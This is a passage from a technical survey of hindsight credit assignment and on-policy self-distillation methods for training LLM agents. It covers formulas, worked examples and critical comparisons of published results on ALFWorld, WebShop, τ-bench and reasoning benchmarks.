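Length normalisation shrinks the differences further. The search query as a whole became 2.67 times as likely once the model saw the outcome, but RELACE's ratio is the fourth root of that, 1.28. If the same change were spread over 40 tokens, the ratio would be 1.02. Normalisation prevents long actions from producing extreme ratios, but it also makes a decisive choice look neutral if the model surrounds it with enough routine text.

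The discount can easily outweigh the remaining differences in weight. HCAPO uses γ = 0.95, so moving an action eight steps closer to the end multiplies its target by about 1.5, which is as much as the largest possible difference in weight. In the shopping example, the targets are 0.90 for the search, 0.92 for the reviews and 1.04 for the purchase. The irrelevant reviews get a higher target than the search because they happened later.

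How much this matters depends on which steps HCAPO compares. Its formula uses group statistics for each time step, while the accompanying analysis uses one average over all steps. Tan and colleagues argue that the overall average helps single out breakthroughs, because it lies between the low values before a breakthrough and the high values after it. But routine actions after the breakthrough also have high values, so they get positive credit as well.

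RELACE compares actions from the same state, which avoids ranking a search against a later purchase. However, its discount factor is 0.6, so one extra step before success lowers the target by 40%, while moving from the highest weight to the lowest lowers it by 33%. The local signal may therefore depend more on the number of steps left than on hindsight.

Both methods also set negative local corrections to zero in successful attempts, which Tan and colleagues call a "do-no-harm" mask. The mask protects useful actions from bad estimates but introduces a bias. If a neutral action's correction is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5 in successful attempts, the mask raises its average there from 0 to +0.25, and actions with noisier estimates get a larger bonus.

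The mask also conflicts with Tan and colleagues' explanation of why their agents take fewer steps. They report that HCAPO penalises redundant actions in successful attempts, and that its WebShop attempts settled at about 5.8 steps, against 7.8 for GRPO. With the mask, a redundant action in a successful attempt can get a smaller bonus than other actions, but not a penalty from hindsight. The discount, which favours short attempts, is another plausible cause. They also found that the share of redundant actions fell during training, but they counted an action as redundant if its score, calculated without the temperature, was at most 0.9. That share would fall in any run that made the model more confident in its actions.

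In a failed attempt, R = 0, so every Qₜ is zero whatever the weights are, and the hindsight scores can't distinguish a good search from the mistake that followed it. Any remaining differences between steps come from the averages the program subtracts. Chakrabarti and Indurthi note this limitation. It is serious because failed attempts often contain useful steps, and early in training most attempts fail. A reward of −1 for failure would let the weights have an effect, but the program would then need ratios that are accurate given failure.

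### Success rates on a graph

GraphHCA can credit useful steps in failed attempts because it does not multiply by the attempt's own return. Zhu and colleagues start from the exact ratio for a successful outcome, Q/V. If the state and action fix the next state s′, the action value equals the chance of success from s′. Writing Φ(s) for the chance of success from state s, the ratio becomes

ρ(s, a) = Φ(s′) / Φ(s)

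This requires deterministic transitions and a chance of success that depends only on the current state, not on the history or the number of steps left. It does not require putting an outcome into a prompt or normalising token probabilities.

To estimate Φ, the program merges all attempts at a task into one graph, as GraphGPO does. It sets Φ̂ to 1 at successful endings and 0 at failed ones, then works out the other states from

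Φ̂(s) = 0.95 × Σₐ q̂(a | s) Φ̂(s′)

where q̂(a | s) is the share of visits to s in which the agent took action a. The discount of 0.95 makes long detours count for less and guarantees a unique solution even if the graph contains loops. The credit for an action is

log max(Φ̂(s′), 0.01) − log max(Φ̂(s), 0.01)

The floor of 0.01 keeps the logarithm finite. In the two-query example, with many attempts, Φ̂ is 0.54 at the start, 0.76 after query A and 0.38 after query B. The credits are +0.34 for A and −0.35 for B, while the exact log ratios are +0.29 and −0.41. The discount shifts both credits by the same amount, so the gap between them is unchanged.

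The program then standardises the credits of all actions taken from the same state. Φ̂(s) is the same for all of them, so it cancels, leaving only differences in log Φ̂(s′). GraphHCA is therefore very close to GRAFT, the graph method that credits changes in average value. The main difference is the logarithm. When the available actions lead to only two distinct values, standardising gives the same result with or without it.

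With three or more values, the logarithm can distort the credit. Suppose three equally common actions lead to success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05. Standardising the rates themselves gives +1.20, +0.05 and −1.25. Standardising their logarithms gives +0.93, +0.46 and −1.39, so the middle action gets substantial positive credit even though its success rate is almost average. None of Zhu and colleagues' ablations removes the logarithm.

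Replacing the prompt with a graph brings back the problems of graph methods, including having no signal when every attempt fails. If a search engine returns different results for the same query, the credit partly reflects which results happened to come back. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimate mixes visits with different histories and numbers of steps remaining.

### Results on household and shopping tasks

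Tan, Chakrabarti and Indurthi, and Zhu and colleagues all trained the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld and WebShop. The table pairs each method's success rate with the GRPO result from the same paper, because GRPO results differ by up to 15 points between papers.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO in the HCAPO paper | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
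| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| GRPO in the RELACE paper | 77.9% | 83.3% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| RELACE | 96.4% | 97.7% | 79.4% | 82.3% |
| GRPO in the GraphHCA paper | 71.1% | 73.4% | 64.1% | 75.4% |
| GraphHCA | 95.7% | 96.9% | 81.3% | 82.4% |

HCAPO's lead over GiGPO was much smaller than its lead over GRPO. On ALFWorld it was less than one point at both model sizes, and on WebShop it was 3.5 points at one size and one point at the other. Tan and colleagues also tested search agents on seven question-answering datasets. They printed averages of 44.3% for a 3B model and 48.3% for the 7B model, but the means of their seven scores are 43.5% and 47.3%. GiGPO averaged 42.1% and 47.2%, so by the recalculated means HCAPO's lead almost disappears with the larger model.

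With the 1.5B model on ALFWorld, HCAPO's success rate was 72.8% when its step-level term had a weight of 0, and rose to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0% at weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence for hindsight credit, but the term also contains the discounted return, the extra normalisation and the mask. A run with every hindsight weight set to 1 would separate the effect of hindsight credit from the effects of these other components, but they don't report one.

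They found that the model sometimes gave lower scores to preparatory actions, such as walking to a place or opening a container. To compensate, they averaged each step's target with the next one's. This raised the 7B model's success rate on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9%, but the 1.5B model's only from 87.0% to 87.2%. They concede that small models may score actions imprecisely, and that adding the outcome to the input makes it unlike the model's usual inputs.

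Chakrabarti and Indurthi's ablation on WebShop with the 1.5B model tests the missing denominator more directly:

| Version | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| GiGPO | 73.8% |
| Weights from the hindsight score alone | 75.8% |
| RELACE weights on the action but not on the actions it is compared with | 60.9% |
| RELACE | 79.4% |

Dividing by the original score added 3.7 points, which supports their criticism of HCAPO. The comparison with GiGPO is less informative because GiGPO used a discount of 0.95 and RELACE used 0.6. RELACE's lead over GraphGPO on WebShop was 0.8 points with the smaller model, well within the variation between runs.

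GraphHCA tied with GraphGPO on WebShop success at 1.5B and led by 0.4 points at 7B. Its lead was larger on ALFWorld, at 4.7 points for the 1.5B model and 2.8 for the 7B model. On Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets, a 3B vision-language model reached 84.0% with GraphHCA, 81.6% with GraphGPO and 71.1% with GRPO.

Zhu and colleagues also tested why averaging over routes helps. They gradually changed the average in the graph formula into a maximum, which ranks actions as GraphGPO's shortest paths do. Success on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, close to GraphGPO's 91.0%. This is good evidence that the frequency of success along a route matters, not just the length of the best route. With step-level credit alone, success was 92.5%, so adding the GRPO credit raised it by 3.2 points. Lowering the discount factor to 0.55 reduced success to 90.7%, partly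 because any state at least eight steps from success then falls below the floor.

### Choosing where to branch

The methods so far depend on the attempts the agent happened to make. If no attempt tried a good alternative at an important point, there is nothing to compare. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore use hindsight to decide where to make new attempts. TreeHCA measures how the likelihood of the reference answer changes over a turn, the same quantity that IGPO uses as a reward:

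δ = ℓ(after the turn) − ℓ(before the turn)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and exp(δ) is a proxy for the hindsight ratio. Because δ depends on the tool's reply, a lucky search result raises it. Unlike IGPO, TreeHCA does not reward the agent for raising the answer's likelihood, so the agent has less incentive to exploit the score.

In the main version, tree construction has four steps:

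1. The agent makes 10 complete attempts at a question.
2. The program finds up to six turns with the lowest δ. Turns with δ below −0.14, a fall of about 13% in the answer's likelihood per token, take priority, and random turns fill any remaining places.
3. At the point just before each chosen turn, the agent tries two new turns. The program picks one of them with probability proportional to exp(δ).
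4. The agent continues from that turn to a final answer, and the program keeps the original branch as well.

The program carries out steps 2 to 4 twice. In one training example, the question was which team Juwan Howard beat to win his first NBA Finals. After three searches, one branch answered with the San Antonio Spurs, which was wrong. The other searched again for the opponent and found the right answer, the Oklahoma City Thunder. The two branches share everything up to the decision to answer or search again, so their outcomes are directly comparable.

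### Exact weights and the normalised backup

Favouring promising turns means that the tree no longer shows how often the ordinary policy would succeed. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that inverse weights can correct for this. Let p(c) be the probability of turn c under the policy, s(c) its score and Z the average score. If the program samples turns with probability q(c) = p(c)s(c)/Z, then for any outcome measure f

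E_q[(Z / s(c)) f(c)] = E_p[f(c)]

For example, suppose two turns are equally likely under the policy and have scores of 1 and 3. The program samples them with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 and gives them weights of 2 and 2/3. Each then contributes half of the average, as it would under the policy.

When one turn is chosen from a small pool, there is also an exact weight, which is the pool's average score divided by the chosen turn's score. Both results hold for any positive scores, so they don't depend on whether the answer's likelihood is a good guide to success.

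TreeHCA's training credit uses a different calculation. Each completed attempt starts with its ordinary GRPO credit, and the program passes these credits back up the tree. At a branching point, the credit is a weighted average over the branches c, with weights

(1/exp(δ_c)) / Σ (1/exp(δ_c′))

where the sum runs over all the branches in the tree at that point. A turn with no branching after it simply inherits the outcome of its attempt, so the credit is still uniform after the last branching point.

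This normalised backup is an approximation. Suppose the original turn had a score of 0.5 and failed. The two new turns scored 2 and 1, and the program chose the first, which succeeded. The exact weight for the new branch's outcome is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, which depends on both the chosen and rejected turns. The backup leaves out the rejected turn and gives the original branch a weight of 0.8 and the new one 0.2. If failure counts as −1 and success as +1, the credit passed back is −0.6, while a plain average would be 0.

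The original branch came directly from the policy, so it needs no correction for selection within a pool. But the program returned to that point because the branch scored badly, so the branch is still unrepresentative. The inverse weights don't correct for this and usually increase the original branch's influence. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that normalised weights are generally biased in finite samples and that their scores are proxies. They present the exact results as motivation for the algorithm, not as a guarantee.

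The experiments compare TreeHCA with AT²PO, which branches where the model is uncertain, using Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B trained on search-based question answering. The scores are exact-match percentages, averaged across test sets and weighted by the size of each set.

| Method | Several searches needed, 4B | Several searches needed, 8B | One search usually enough, 4B | One search usually enough, 8B |
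| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 46.0% | 48.0% | 55.0% | 56.3% |
| AT²PO | 47.6% | 48.4% | 55.6% | 56.8% |
| TreeHCA | 48.5% | 50.3% | 56.4% | 58.8% |

On the harder group of questions, TreeHCA's standard deviation over three runs was 0.75 points for the 4B model and 1.27 for the 8B model. Training the 4B model took 34.4 hours with TreeHCA and 31.5 with AT²PO. Training the 8B model took 36.2 and 32.6 hours, respectively.

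An ablation with the 4B model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, varied the branching rule and the credit rule separately:

| Where to branch | Credit rule | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low δ | TreeHCA | 51.8% |
| High uncertainty | TreeHCA | 51.2% |
| High uncertainty | AT²PO | 50.8% |
| Low δ | AT²PO | 49.6% |
| At random | TreeHCA | 49.0% |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the branching and credit rules work best as a pair. Their evidence is weak, because each row of the ablation comes from a single run, and TreeHCA's HotpotQA score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across three runs. The ablation also omits a plain average over branches, so it can't show whether the inverse weights help.

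The Qwen2.5-3B experiment used a different version, which scored 44.9%, compared with 43.9% for the best of the other tree methods. This version monitors δ while the agent works. When a turn scores badly, the agent tries two alternatives and continues from one of them. The published algorithm returns a single chain of turns, without the original branch. If the implementation follows it, the backup has no branches to average, and the result tests the selection of turns but not the inverse weights.

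## Self-distillation from hindsight

HCAPO and RELACE rescore an action with the outcome in the prompt and use the score to reweight the trajectory's return. On-policy self-distillation instead uses the change in token probabilities as the credit itself. Distillation means training one model to match another's probabilities. In self-distillation, the same model is the student when given the ordinary prompt and the self-teacher when the prompt also includes hindsight, such as the correct answer, test results or an error message. A token gets positive credit if the hindsight makes it more likely and negative credit if it makes it less likely.

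### SDPO

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). For a question x, an answer y and feedback f, it minimises

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y<ₜ) ‖ π(· | x, f, y<ₜ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's and the teacher's next-token probabilities, and the program treats the teacher's as fixed. The gradient of this loss is a policy gradient in which every possible next token v has the credit

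Aₜ(v) = log [π(v | x, f, y<ₜ) / π(v | x, y<ₜ)]

GRPO assigns one number to a whole answer, while SDPO assigns up to 101 numbers to each token position, because its implementation tracks the student's 100 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. SDPO can therefore raise the probability of a better token that the student didn't write.

In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote code that returned the numbers from 1 to n and received feedback not to include n. The teacher's probabilities differed from the student's mainly where the code set the end of the range. For a failed attempt, the feedback can also include a successful attempt from the same group. When the attempt being scored is itself successful, the teacher is given that same attempt as the sample solution and can copy it. The credit for each token may then reflect how unlikely the student was to produce it. The same problem arises when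 a hindsight ratio conditions on the full transcript.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, SDPO scored 48.8% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Both methods were trained and tested on the same 131 problems, although training used only half of each problem's tests.

Hübotter and colleagues also trained two models on science questions and tool use without error messages, so successful attempts were the only feedback. The best accuracy within five hours of training averaged 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's.

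| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

Chemistry supplies about nine-tenths of SDPO's total lead. On the other four tasks, the lead averages 0.4 points.

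Finer credit explains only part of SDPO's gain on programming problems. SDPO still beat GRPO when its credits were averaged into one number per answer, so the extra information in the feedback helps even when the credits don't locate the error. Separate credits for each position did better, and credits for many candidate tokens did better still. SDPO also depends on how well the model can use feedback. Its advantage almost disappeared with the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

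Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that these credits are biased estimates of the advantage, because they come from the teacher's predictions rather than the reward. Mixing in some GRPO credit helped a 0.6B model but slightly hurt the 8B model.

### What the credits add up to

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, asked what this credit measures. They assume that the model's probabilities with and without feedback both come from one joint distribution P over responses and feedback. The same use of Bayes' rule that gives the hindsight ratio then turns the credit for a written token into

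log P(f | x, y≤ₜ) − log P(f | x, y<ₜ)

This is the change in how well the text so far predicts the feedback. The intermediate terms cancel in the sum, which leaves

log [P(f | x, y) / P(f | x)]

This total is the pointwise mutual information between the response and the feedback, which measures how much more likely the feedback becomes once the response is known. In the two-query example, suppose the feedback is that the answer was right. Query A's log ratio is +0.29 and the right answer's is ln(1/0.8) = +0.22, so the total is ln(1/0.6) = +0.51.

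Training does not guarantee that a joint distribution exists, because a model's responses to two different prompts need not be consistent with each other. Shen and colleagues tested one consequence of the assumption on 100 multiple-choice questions in materials science. They told the model in turn that A, B, C or D was correct and recorded its probabilities for the answer letter. If the assumption holds, the model's ordinary probabilities must be a weighted average of these four sets. The probabilities fit such an average to within 0.001 on all 100 questions for Qwen3-8B and on 80 for OLMo-3-7B. OLMo ignored the hint on many of the questions where it failed the test.

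The check is easy to pass, however. Qwen3-8B almost always repeated whichever letter it was given, and a weighted average of four distributions, each concentrated on a different letter, can match almost any set of probabilities over those letters. Shen and colleagues note that the check covers only the answer letter, not tokens in the middle of a response.

Error messages fit the theory less well than correct answers do. If P described how feedback arises, a token that caused a division by zero would make the message "division by zero" more likely and earn positive credit. SDPO avoids this because the teacher's prompt asks for a correct solution, so the model treats the message as a warning. Its probabilities then describe what to write after reading the message rather than what usually precedes it.

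### Credit for stock phrases

Even if the assumption holds, a response can predict the feedback for reasons unrelated to the question. In a programming example, Shen and colleagues found that "import" and "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. One likely cause is that the teacher's prompt can contain a successful attempt by the same model, and the model tends to repeat its phrases.

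Their correction, CREDIT, scores the response a second time with the question swapped for another one from the batch and the feedback left in place. With C other questions x′ₖ, the corrected credit for token v is

Rₜ(v) = Aₜ(v) − (λ/C) Σₖ log π(v | x′ₖ, f, y<ₜ)

The experiments use C = 1 and λ = 0.1. Suppose feedback raises the probability of a stock opening from 0.6 to 0.9 and that of the word "swap" from 0.2 to 0.3. Both tokens receive a credit of +0.41 before correction. If the opening still has a probability of 0.9 under another question, its corrected credit is +0.42. If "swap" has a probability of only 0.001 under that question, its corrected credit is +1.10.

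As the example shows, CREDIT mostly works by raising the credit of specific words. The bonus goes to any token that is unlikely under the other question, including one that is irrelevant to both. Subtracting the whole self-distillation credit under the other question would avoid this side effect but would need another pass through the model. The side effect may be one reason only a weak correction helps; scores on LiveCodeBench fell steadily as λ rose above 0.1.

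| Method | Science and tool use, Qwen3-8B | Science and tool use, OLMo-3-7B | LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDPO | 66.0% | 63.8% | 48.1% |
| CREDIT | 67.0% | 68.2% | 49.8% |

More than half of the gain with OLMo comes from biology, where the score rose from 42.0% to 54.1%. Each of those scores has a 95% margin of more than 11 points. Even if the gain is small, CREDIT adds only about 1% to training time.

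The logarithm causes another distortion, which Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*. Suppose feedback raises the probability of the right token from 95% to 98% and that of a wrong one from 1% to 1.2%. The log ratios are 0.03 and 0.18, so the wrong token gets six times as much credit. Moeini and colleagues instead divide each increase by how far the original probability was from 100%, which gives the right token 0.6 and the wrong one 0.002. They also compare the teacher with and without feedback, so that differences in style between teacher and student cancel out. Their full method, which also trains on answers that the teacher writes, outperformed SDPO on trivia, science and agent tasks.

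### Taking the direction from the reward

Another method, OPSD, gives the teacher a worked reference solution. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, found that a model trained this way began to cite a solution it didn't have. In one answer it wrote that "the reference solution says 'No'" and then questioned its own calculation. These citations became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 20.

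Yang and colleagues attribute this to information the student lacks. The student can at best match the teacher's average over all the solutions the teacher might have seen. The remaining differences average to zero but add noise to every update, and Yang and colleagues argue that this noise drives the model to memorise links between questions and answers. Even a student that matched the average perfectly would learn to mention a reference solution, because a teacher with any such solution in its prompt gives some probability to mentioning it.

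Their alternative, RLSD, uses the teacher only to adjust the size of the GRPO credit A:

Âₜ = A × [(1 − λ) + λ clip(wₜ, 0.8, 1.2)]

In a successful answer, wₜ is the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's. In a failed answer, it is the inverse of that ratio, so tokens that are less probable under the teacher than under the student get more of the blame. Only the reward determines whether each token's credit is positive or negative.

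This preserves the sign of each update but, as with Self-Credit, not the average update. For example, if half of all answers succeed, GRPO gives advantages of ±0.5, and the teacher makes a harmless phrase 1.2 times as likely, then with λ = 1 the phrase receives +0.60 in successes and −0.42 in failures, which averages +0.09 instead of zero. The teacher's preferences still influence the direction of training, so Yang and colleagues' claim that the design is immune to leakage is too strong.

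On five visual reasoning benchmarks, RLSD averaged 56.2%, GRPO 53.9%, SDPO 52.7% and OPSD 52.5%, while the base model scored 51.5%. λ started at 0.5 and fell to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, so the teacher could change a token's credit by at most 10%, and after step 50 the method was ordinary GRPO. A gain of 2.3 points over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment.

Several of these methods did worse in other papers' tests. *CEPO* (2026) reports that OPSD and SDPO both scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks. In *H2SD* (2026), by Cai, Ma and colleagues, RLSD scored below GRPO with both models tested.

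For a correct answer, H2SD adjusts the size of the credit as RLSD does, but the teacher's prompt contains that answer and an instruction to rephrase it. For a wrong answer, the student learns to match a teacher whose prompt contains a hint with key steps and the final answer. Matching this teacher can suggest better tokens, whereas RLSD can only change the weight of tokens already written.

With Qwen3-30B, H2SD averaged 50.1% on logic puzzles and mathematics, and GRPO averaged 36.6%. The Sudoku score rose from 21.5% to 62.5%, but the mathematics score rose only from 69.2% to 69.9%. A stronger model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote hints for H2SD, but GRPO received none. OPSD and RLSD received the same hints and did much worse than H2SD, so Cai and colleagues have good evidence that how a method uses hints matters.

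### Changing the teacher's prompt

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* that using a complete demonstration as hindsight made agents worse than no training, even though it would seem to be the most informative kind. They tested Qwen3-4B on WebShop and on the retail part of τ-bench, a simulation of customer service.

| Training | τ-bench retail | WebShop |
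| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.2% | 21.8% |
| Teacher with a successful demonstration | 22.5% | 17.4% |
| Teacher with the environment's next reply | 30.4% | 37.5% |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 65.0% |
| HINT | 34.9% | 68.8% |

The HINT paper attributes the damage to copying. The teacher favours whatever the demonstration did, even if the student's own history calls for a different action. In HINT, the model reads the finished trajectory and its outcome, then writes a short diagnosis of each turn. For each turn, the teacher sees that turn's diagnosis, the environment's reply and the final outcome, but no later turns. In one case, an agent invented a customer's identity and looked it up with the wrong tool. The environment replied only "user not found", which led the teacher to correct the invented details. With the diagnosis, the teacher corrected the choice of tool instead.

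HINT used one attempt per task, compared with eight for GRPO, and took about half as much computing time. About a third of the diagnoses were wrong or empty. An agent trained to imitate the corrections proposed in the diagnoses scored only 29.1% on τ-bench. Using the diagnoses only in the teacher's prompt seems to limit the damage from bad ones.

*SD-Search* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) shows the teacher the search queries from every attempt in a GRPO group, each attempt labelled correct or incorrect. It leaves out the retrieved documents, the reasoning and the answers, because the teacher could otherwise find the answer in its prompt and skip the search, and the student would learn to search less. SD-Search adds self-distillation to ordinary GRPO and applies it only to the tokens of search queries.

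SD-Search averaged 42.8% on seven question-answering datasets with Qwen2.5-3B and 47.6% with the 7B model, which is 2.3 and 2.1 points above AutoRefine, which trains on outcomes. The labels are crude because Ma and colleagues count an answer as correct if it shares any word with the reference.

*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that the environment's replies alone help only modestly. On τ-bench, SDPO raised a 4B model from 27.2% to 30.4%, while GRPO reached 33.3%. Part of the problem was that the student had little to learn from the teacher, which in a similar run succeeded on only 30.1% of tasks even with feedback in its prompt.

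Guo and colleagues also trained the model to predict the environment's replies. The teacher's success rate rose to 46.7% and the student's to 38.7%. Prediction without self-distillation lowered the student's rate to 20.1%, so the gain required both methods. Their τ-bench scores and average numbers of turns for the untrained model and both kinds of SDPO teacher exactly match those in the HINT paper, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence on how well feedback alone works.

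### Reasoning that the student still needs

A teacher that has the solution doesn't need to hesitate, try alternatives or check its work, but the student might. Suppose the model writes "Wait" in half of its attempts, and 60% of those attempts succeed, compared with 40% of the others. The exact hindsight ratio for "Wait" given success is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so its credit is ln 1.2 = +0.18. If the same model writes "Wait" only 5% of the time when the solution is in its prompt, self-distillation gives the word a credit of ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.3. The two values differ because the hindsight ratio is based on ordinary attempts that succeeded, while self-distillation uses the probabilities of a model that already had the answer.

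The imitation gap arises when a policy learns from an expert that has information the policy won't have in use. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the term is used in research on robots and other agents.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured the effect with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Without help, its answers to 100 mathematics problems averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 markers of uncertainty, such as "wait" and "maybe". With the full solution in the prompt, the averages fell to 1,873 tokens and 8.8 markers. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition was 54.8% before training, 51.0% after training on the unaided answers and 20.2% after training on the solution-guided ones.

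SDPO with full solutions reduced AIME accuracy by about 40% in relative terms, while GRPO raised it slightly. To test whether the missing markers caused the decline, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on ten of these markers. Answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than with SDPO. This supports their explanation, but penalising any ten common words might also lower accuracy.

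Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, separated the effect of the solution from that of distillation. All five models they tested had training in long reasoning, and all five got worse at competition mathematics with a self-teacher that had the solution. For Qwen3-1.7B they also tried a larger teacher:

| Teacher | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
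| None (untrained) | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B without the solution | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with the solution | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the solution | 30.8% |

The 4,096-token limit on training answers does not seem to explain the decline, even though test answers could reach 38,912 tokens, because the larger teacher without the solution improved the student under the same limit. That teacher gave words of self-correction positive credit, but gave them negative credit once it had the solution. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution.

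Substantial results also favour self-distillation. SDPO gave shorter and more accurate answers in chemistry, and HINT raised agents' success while shortening their interactions. Kaur and colleagues found that self-distillation often helped when answers had to fit within 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, because the trained models reasoned more briefly. They also found no overall harm to Qwen3-4B when they turned off its long reasoning during training and turned it back on for testing.

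Kim and colleagues suggest that the variety of tasks explains much of the disagreement. The chemistry set has only six main types of question, and the programming experiment tested the model on its training problems. With up to 128 mathematics problems, a model trained with SDPO learned them quickly and gave answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. On unseen problems, it did worse than the untrained model, even with the full training set. Hesitation may be useful on new problems even if it is dispensable on familiar ones. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, also concludes that the harm comes from the kind of information the teacher has, not from self-distillation.

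Some of the gains may not come from hindsight. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compared teachers with and without worked solutions at three sizes of Qwen3. Teachers given only the problem often did as well or better. The largest gains came when the teacher used its long-reasoning mode and the student did not. Teachers given the solution could solve hard problems, but they did not reliably identify the student's errors, and their token probabilities did not favour correct answers over wrong ones.

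## What published comparisons can show about credit

A higher test score does not prove that a method's credit estimates match each action's effect on the outcome. Yao and colleagues infer from GRAFT's higher scores that its advantages are more accurate than GraphGPO's, but a better discount or normalisation could also have raised the scores.

### When an action's effect can be identified

Zhang defines an action's effect as a comparison between two branches that start from the same state:

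Δ = E[R(a) − R(a′)]

Here R(a) is the reward after the agent's actual action a, and R(a′) is the reward after a reference action a′ drawn from a stated distribution. A protocol fixes everything else, including which policy finishes the task, how long it may take and how a checker grades the result.

The answer depends on these choices. In the two-query example, query A has an effect of +0.2 compared with the agent's usual mix of queries (this is its advantage) and +0.4 compared with query B. The effect would be zero if a stronger model took over after the query and answered correctly 90% of the time whichever query was used. Zhang proposes that papers declare such choices on a standard card, though independent researchers have not yet tested it.

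Zhang's first proposition is that if the program restores the same state before trying each action, and both branches follow the same protocol, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing one action over the other. The branches can use separate random numbers or share them. If query A leads to a right answer with probability 0.8 and query B with probability 0.4, the difference in reward has a variance of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 with separate random numbers. If one random draw between 0 and 1 decides both answers, with A right below 0.8 and B right below 0.4, the variance falls to 0.24 and the average difference is still 0.4.

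With recorded trajectories, it must also be true that nothing outside the recorded state influences both the action and the outcome, and that the agent sometimes takes each of the actions.

The second proposition shows what can go wrong without them. Suppose a hidden variable Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the text before the action is always the same. The agent takes action 1 when Z is 1 and action 0 when Z is 0, and it always earns a reward of 1. Two different worlds could produce this log:

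| Hidden Z | Action taken | Reward observed | Reward for the other action, first world | Reward for the other action, second world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first world, action 1 would always earn 1 and action 0 would earn 1 half the time, so the effect of choosing action 1 is +1/2. In the second world, the two actions' rewards are swapped, so the effect is −1/2. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two worlds, because the log is identical in both.

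The example works only because the action depends on Z, which can't be determined from the text. A language model that acts on its complete prompt can't use such hidden information, since its choice depends only on the prompt and random sampling. If the log contains the whole prompt, we can estimate an action's effect, averaged over the hidden states, from repeated visits to the same prompt. The proposition is a more serious problem for logs that leave out something the agent saw, for human demonstrations, and for methods that match turns by only part of their history.

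Matching by observation can produce this kind of error. In the earlier fridge example, the agent succeeds 90% of the time with the potato and 30% of the time without it, and both situations are equally common. Suppose its next action doesn't affect success, but it opens the fridge in 80% of visits with the potato and 20% of visits without it. Success then follows 78% of the visits where it opens the fridge and 42% of the others, so opening the fridge seems to add 36 percentage points even though it has no effect.

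This error cancels out in GiGPO's average update, as explained earlier. ECPO assigns the same credit to every use of an action in a matched state, so the error would affect its update. An algorithm can therefore still train a model correctly with a poor measure of an action's effect, depending on how it uses that measure.

Zhang sorts evidence about credit into four kinds: experiments with restored states, logs that meet the two conditions, counterfactuals generated by a model, and predictions or other proxies. Any of them may help training. The scores used in HCAPO, RELACE and TRACE are proxies unless they are checked against restarts.

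### Three kinds of replay

A program can return to an earlier point in a trajectory in three ways:

- It can feed the text so far back into the model as a new prompt, as VinePPO does.
- It can resume the exact decoding state, which includes the intermediate results that the model stored for each earlier token and the state of the random sampler.
- It can restore the environment, for example by reloading a saved copy of a file system. Resetting a sandbox can take from seconds to minutes, as Zhang notes.

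Branching an agent's run from a given point requires restoring the environment as well as the text or decoding state. If the first branch deleted a file, the second branch starts from a different state than the first did, even when the transcripts up to that point are identical.

Feeding the text back in would reproduce the decoding state if processors did exact arithmetic, but they round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order changes with the other requests in the batch and with whether the model is reading or generating a token. Matteson (2026) measured the consequences on GSM8K in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*.

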